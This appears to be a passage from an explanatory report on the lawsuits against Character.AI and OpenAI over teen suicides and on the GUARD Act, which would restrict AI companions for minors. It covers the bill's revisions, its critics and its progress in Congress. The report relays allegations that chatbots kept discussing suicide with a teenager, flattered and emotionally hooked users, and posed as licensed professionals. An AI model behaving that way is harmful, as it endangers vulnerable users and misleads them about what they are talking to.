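The same defendants settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, according to CNN's Duffy. Doe lives in Texas, so her case may be among them. The parties did not disclose the terms when they announced the settlements, and no court had ruled on whether Character.AI's design caused Sewell's death.

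In a November 2025 filing in the Raines' case, OpenAI denied causing Adam's death and blamed his misuse of ChatGPT. It said he had broken its terms, which bar minors from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent and bar anyone from evading its safeguards. It also said ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Those referrals count in OpenAI's favor, but they also make it harder to explain why ChatGPT kept discussing suicide with him.

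In February 2026 the San Francisco Superior Court joined the case with 11 others, against the Raines' wishes, and paused them all until a coordinating judge took over (*Order Re*, 2026). In their petition, the other families blame a memory that stores intimate details, imitated empathy, heightened sycophancy, constant prompting to continue, and round-the-clock availability. By August the cases were before Judge Ethan Schulman, who approved a joint team of lawyers to lead them, and Microsoft was also a defendant (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026).

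There were 33 coordinated suits by December 1, 2026, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or, as OpenAI argues, a service. People suing over a service usually have to prove negligence, while the maker of a defective product can be liable without it. Richard Blumenthal anticipated this dispute at the hearing when he compared chatbots to a car with faulty brakes.

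One of the newer suits is also relevant to OpenAI's promises. Charbel Habib's son Mathias, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026, seven months after Altman published his plan. Habib alleges that ChatGPT neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services when the boy expressed suicidal thoughts. If the logs support his allegation, OpenAI will have to explain why its new protections failed.

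Like the families, state governments have since gone to court. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general announced separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI on October 14, 2026, and that many of their claims resemble those Meta settled in August.

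## The GUARD Act, its critics and its progress in Congress

On October 28, 2025, six weeks after Megan Garcia and Robbie Torney asked senators to keep AI companions away from everyone under 18, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a bill to do so. The bill, S. 3062, is called the Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act, or GUARD Act. Axios' *Hawley circulating draft AI chatbot bill* (2025) had described a draft in mid-October. Katie Britt and the Democrats Mark Warner, Chris Murphy and Mark Kelly also sponsored the bill from the start.

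Hawley rewrote the GUARD Act in April 2026, before the Senate Judiciary Committee voted on it, using a substitute amendment, which replaces a bill's whole text. Some of the best-known criticisms of the bill apply only to the October version.

### What the bill would require

The main rule is that a company offering an AI companion must keep minors from using it. In the version the committee approved, the U.S. Senate's *GUARD Act* (2026), an AI companion is a chatbot that simulates "a sustained interpersonal relationship or emotional interaction with the user" in at least one of these ways:

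- It persistently responds in ways that suggest affection or attachment to the user, or it "engages in interactions involving emotional disclosures from the user."
- It has a lasting identity, persona or character and presents itself as a sentient being, a fictional character or a social entity.

The invented characters on Character.AI clearly meet the second test. ChatGPT usually has no such persona, so its status depends mostly on the first test. The bill exempts software that gives only "contextualized replies" and cannot discuss anything outside a narrow purpose. This exemption would probably cover an airline's rebooking assistant.

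The law would take effect 180 days after enactment. On that day companies would have to freeze every existing companion account until age verification showed that the user was an adult. New users would face the same check, and companies would have to repeat it periodically. A typed birth date would not be enough. A company could accept a government identity document, or age information that a bank, app store or operating system provider had already taken from one. It could also use any other "commercially reasonable" method of telling whether someone is an adult.

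The disclosure rules cover all chatbots and users of all ages. A chatbot would have to state at the start of each conversation that it is an AI system and not a human, and it could not claim otherwise when asked. It also could not pose as a licensed professional, as Garcia said Character.AI's chatbots had done with her son. It would have to tell users regularly that it does not provide medical, legal, financial or psychological services.

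The two new crimes apply to all chatbots too. One is making a chatbot publicly available while knowing, or recklessly disregarding, that it engages minors in sexually explicit conduct or provides them with certain sexual material. The other concerns a chatbot that "solicits, induces, or coerces minors" to commit suicide, injure themselves, or carry out homicide or imminent violence. Because recklessness is enough, prosecutors would not have to prove that a company wanted the harm. The maximum punishment is a $250,000 fine per offense, with no prison term.

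The US attorney general could sue over breaches of the age, disclosure and access rules, seeking court orders and civil penalties of up to $250,000 per violation. State attorneys general could seek only court orders. The bill gives families no new right to sue. It would leave in place state laws that protect chatbot users at least as well as it does, which is consistent with Hawley's opposition to the moratorium on state AI regulation.

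### How the bill changed

The *GUARD Act* (U.S. Senate, October 2025) was much broader than Hawley's rewrite, the *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute* (U.S. Senate, 2026).

| | October 2025 text | April 2026 substitute |
|---|---|---|
| AI companion | Gives human-like replies and is designed to encourage or facilitate simulated friendship, emotional interaction or therapy | Simulates a sustained relationship or emotional interaction, through affection, emotional disclosures or a lasting persona |
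| Who must prove their age | Users of any AI chatbot | Users of AI companions |
| Notice that the chatbot is not human | At the start and every 30 minutes | At the start |
| Maximum fine or civil penalty | $100,000 | $250,000 |
| Attorney general's powers | Subpoenas and broad rulemaking | No subpoena power in the bill, and limited rulemaking |

The change in who must prove their age affects the most people. Under the October text, an adult would have needed a verified account to ask a chatbot for a recipe.

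Hawley also narrowed the crimes. The October version would have made it illegal to design or develop a chatbot while knowing that it "poses a risk" of soliciting sexual conduct from minors, which might describe almost any general chatbot. The substitute applies only if the chatbot actually does what the bill forbids, and only to those who offer it to the public. But the October offense on suicide and self-harm protected users of any age, while the new one protects only minors, so the substitute's criminal provisions do not address Matthew Raine's concern about young adults.

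The text the committee reported to the full Senate on May 11 matches the substitute except for small changes in wording and punctuation, such as "1 or more" for "one or more." The printed bill contains both the October text, which is struck out, and the new version, which may help explain why some accounts mix them up. Medill, Northwestern University's journalism school, reported after the vote that the bill would make all chatbots verify a user's age, but only the October text would have done so. The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill* described a crime committed by AI companions that "knowingly" ask children for sexual content, but the defendant would be whoever offers the chatbot, and the offense also covers other chatbots.

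### Homework, then a breakup

The definition is hardest to apply to a general chatbot. A 16-year-old might ask one for help with algebra and, an hour later, tell it that his girlfriend has left him.

Under the October text of the GUARD Act, a student would have had to prove his age before asking a chatbot about algebra. Once the company knew he was a minor, his access would have depended on whether it had designed the chatbot to encourage or facilitate emotional interaction. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, argued that this wording would easily cover general tools like ChatGPT. A company could reply that it had built an all-purpose assistant, but that would be less convincing if it had trained the assistant to sound warm and ask how users feel.

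Under the substitute, helping the boy with algebra would not make the chatbot a companion, but responding to his breakup might. His account of the breakup is an emotional disclosure, and the word "persistent" limits the clause on affection but not the clause on disclosures. The answer therefore depends on whether the chatbot also simulates "a sustained interpersonal relationship or emotional interaction." If "sustained" describes both the relationship and the interaction, a sympathetic reply and a suggestion to call a friend would not make the chatbot a companion. If it describes only the relationship, a few kind sentences might. The first reading fits the substitute's narrowing of the bill, but a cautious company's lawyer would not rely on it. A chatbot that remembers the girlfriend, asks about her the next day and tells the boy it missed him would probably be a companion on either reading.

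The bill also classifies the chatbot as a whole rather than individual conversations. If talking about the breakup makes the chatbot an AI companion, the company should have checked the boy's age before helping him with algebra, and he loses the homework help as well. The company could verify everyone's age, or give unverified users a version that steers away from emotional conversations. The text does not settle whether that version would count as a separate chatbot. The attorney general might clarify this by regulation, but could not add requirements the act does not expressly authorize.

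A restricted version would still help with homework and would prevent the attachment that worries the sponsors. It would also not give advice to teenagers who want it on an ordinary bad day, as some in McBain and colleagues' survey did.

### Breadth and free speech

Shortly before the committee vote, EFF warned that the bill could stop a student from using a homework tool or a teenager from returning a purchase through a customer service chat. It argued that vague terms and large fines would lead companies to block minors. After the rewrite, EFF acknowledged that the bill focused more narrowly on companions, but objected that a customer service chatbot that responds kindly to frustration might still count as one. The exemption for narrow tools answers much of that objection, but not all of it, because many customer service chatbots run on general models that customers can get to discuss other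 subjects. EFF's warning is strongest for general assistants, as the breakup example suggests.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy think tank, argues in *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids’ Best Interests on AI Companions* (2026) that the law would probably fail in court. It says the bill restricts a wide range of speech and is not content-neutral, meaning that its limits depend on what the speech is about. Courts usually uphold such a law only if it is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling government interest.

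Hawley drafted the bill with this challenge in mind. Its findings call protecting children from unaccountable companions "a compelling governmental interest," and the substitute adds a clause that would preserve the rest of the law if a court struck down one part. Judges do not have to accept Congress's finding, but the government could cite the parents' testimony as evidence for it. Narrow tailoring is harder to show, because opponents could point to parental controls as a less restrictive option. In June 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornography sites, but that case concerned sexual material that states may keep from minors, and most conversations with a companion are not in that category. The government could also argue that a chatbot's output is not protected speech, a question that Judge Anne Conway left open in Garcia's case.

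When he introduced the bill, Hawley said Congress had "a moral duty to enact bright-line rules," according to his office's *Hawley Introduces Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots with Parents, Colleagues* (2025). The age limit of 18 fits that description, but the definition of a companion leaves room for interpretation.

Murphy made a broader case for the ban, saying that nearly 70 percent of teenagers were turning to chatbots "as a substitute for friendship." The Common Sense Media survey shows only that about that many had ever tried a companion. ITIF replies that most young people treat companions as a tool, and that companions can help with tutoring, emotional support and social skills. That may be true of most users, but it does not answer the sponsors' concern about the minority who come to depend on them.

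NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies, overstates the bill's effects in its *Letter of Opposition to Unconstitutional Censorship of American AI Systems* (2026). The letter told the committee that the bill was a "wholesale ban on AI use for under-18's" and a ban on speech about law, medicine, finance and psychology, but neither version forbids a chatbot to answer a medical question. The required notice could still be awkward for a company whose chatbot offers health advice, since the chatbot would have to say that it does not provide medical services.

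### Identity data

On the day of the vote, NetChoice's *Senate Judiciary Should Oppose Digital ID Mandate for Chatbots* called the bill a "privacy nightmare" and cited warnings from more than 430 privacy and security experts about identity checks for digital tools. It still described the checks as applying to all users of AI services. The privacy concern remains for people who use companions, though, because intimate conversations are what users would least like linked to their legal names, and EFF notes that hackers have repeatedly breached firms that verify ages.

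To protect privacy, the bill lets a company collect only the minimum data needed to establish that a user is an adult or to comply with the act. The company must encrypt the data in transit, protect it against unauthorized access, and keep it no longer than reasonably necessary. It may not sell or share the data. The substitute extends these duties to outside verification firms and excludes firms with close ties to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. It also accepts age information from a bank or app store, so a chatbot company can verify a user's age without seeing their identity document.

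These rules would reduce the risk, but the requirement to repeat the checks undermines them. EFF points out that a company must either keep the sensitive data or collect it again, and the bill does not specify how often. Some adults would also lose access, because millions of Americans have no current identity document or account at a major bank. The "commercially reasonable" option might help them, for example by allowing software that estimates age from a face, but many people would find a face scan just as intrusive. Neither version gives users a way to appeal a mistake.

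### Parents

ITIF is right that the bill leaves parents no say. They cannot consent for a child or open an account for one, and a 17-year-old faces the same ban as a 13-year-old. EFF gives the example of a deployed military parent who sets up an AI storyteller with a lasting character for a young child. Under the substitute, even letting the child use the parent's verified account seems to break the rules, since each person using a companion needs their own verified account.

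The sponsors reply that the danger comes from the product and that companies have lost the right to ask for trust. Blumenthal said "Big Tech has betrayed any claim" to it. Jane Doe's testimony partly supports this reply, because her son came to harm despite her parental controls. A parent's permission is a weak safeguard if the parent cannot see the conversations. But her experience does not show that better controls would fail, and it provides little evidence about a supervised storytelling chatbot. The sponsors have chosen a rule that is simple to state over one that allows for differences between families.

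ITIF also complains that the amended bill leaves a patchwork of state laws in place. The October text also left those laws in place, which was a deliberate choice by Hawley. A longer report, *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose 2026), counts nearly 100 state bills on chatbot safety and recommends transparency, targeted safeguards and parental controls instead of bans.

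### The committee vote

*Hawley Bill to Protect Children from AI Chatbots Gains New Cosponsors* (2025), from Senator Hawley's office, announced a larger group of cosponsors for the GUARD Act that December, including the Republicans Tom Cotton and Mike Lee. In March 2026, Hawley described the bill as the least Congress could do about AI. He doubted that members could agree on anything if they could not agree to protect children from chatbots, according to Axios' *Sen. Hawley says AI profits don't justify "destroying children's lives"* (2026). By May, the bill had 19 cosponsors, 13 of them Democrats.

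Axios' *Grieving parents push Congress to crack down on AI chatbots* (2026) reported that bereaved parents wrote to the leaders of the Judiciary and Commerce committees before the Judiciary Committee voted on the GUARD Act. Some families were in the room when the committee approved the bill on April 30, according to *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), from Hawley's office. The vote was 22 to 0, despite what Hawley called a "vociferous last-minute lobbying campaign by industry" in Fox News' *Hawley champions GUARD Act*.

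Blake Moore, a Utah Republican, and Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, introduced a companion bill in the House the same day, according to IAPP's *US Senate Judiciary tees up AI chatbot, companion safety debate*. The findings in their bill, H.R. 8623 (U.S. Congress, *GUARD Act*, 2026), keep the October wording about chatbots in general, while the findings in the Senate bill now refer to companions.

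Hawley demanded that the Senate majority leader, John Thune, bring the bill to the floor immediately, and threatened to force the issue if he did not. A committee vote does not guarantee floor time. Most bills need 60 votes to pass the Senate. A senator can ask to pass a bill by unanimous consent, but a single objection defeats the request.

### Rival bills

Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, and Brian Schatz introduced the main alternative, the CHATBOT Act, days before the Judiciary vote. It relies on accounts that let parents manage a child's use of chatbots, a role the GUARD Act denies them. For the 16-year-old with the breakup, the result would depend largely on his parents' settings and less on whether the chatbot counted as a companion.

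Writing for EFF, Mullin (2026), in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*, objects to this approach too, because Congress would be choosing how families should supervise their children. Even so, the Commerce Committee unanimously approved a package of child safety bills on August 5 that would require AI companies to create "family accounts," according to Birnbaum (2026), in *Meta, Google Online Child Safety Rules Advance in US Senate*. Senate committees had now unanimously approved two quite different ways of protecting children from chatbots.

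The House had passed its child safety package, the Kids Internet and Digital Safety (KIDS) Act, on June 29, according to PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026). The two chambers disagree mainly over social media. The Senate's Kids Online Safety Act would impose a legal duty on platforms to prevent certain harms to minors, and the House package would not. In the fall, Blumenthal asked the Senate to pass its version by unanimous consent, but Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected, according to Roll Call's *Houchin looks to push kids social media ban in lame duck* (2026).

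### Status in December 2026

Hawley and Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote in September on their proposal for a federal program to assess and monitor AI systems, which is separate from the GUARD Act (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). House Speaker Mike Johnson signaled that his chamber would not take up AI legislation before a recess that lasted until after the November elections.

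When Congress returned, Hawley had more immediate hopes for other bills. *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* (Mollenkamp, 2026) reports that his bill with Durbin to help victims of child sexual abuse sue online platforms was part of an amendment to the Senate's annual defense bill. On November 16 the two senators introduced another bill, to stop companies from using agreements signed in advance to force cases of children harmed online into private arbitration. Jane Doe had faced such an agreement when she sued Character.AI.

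As of December 5, 2026, the GUARD Act had been on the Senate calendar for almost seven months, with no public record of a floor vote in either chamber. This Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Unless both chambers pass the same text before then and it becomes law, the bill will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it and seek a new committee vote.
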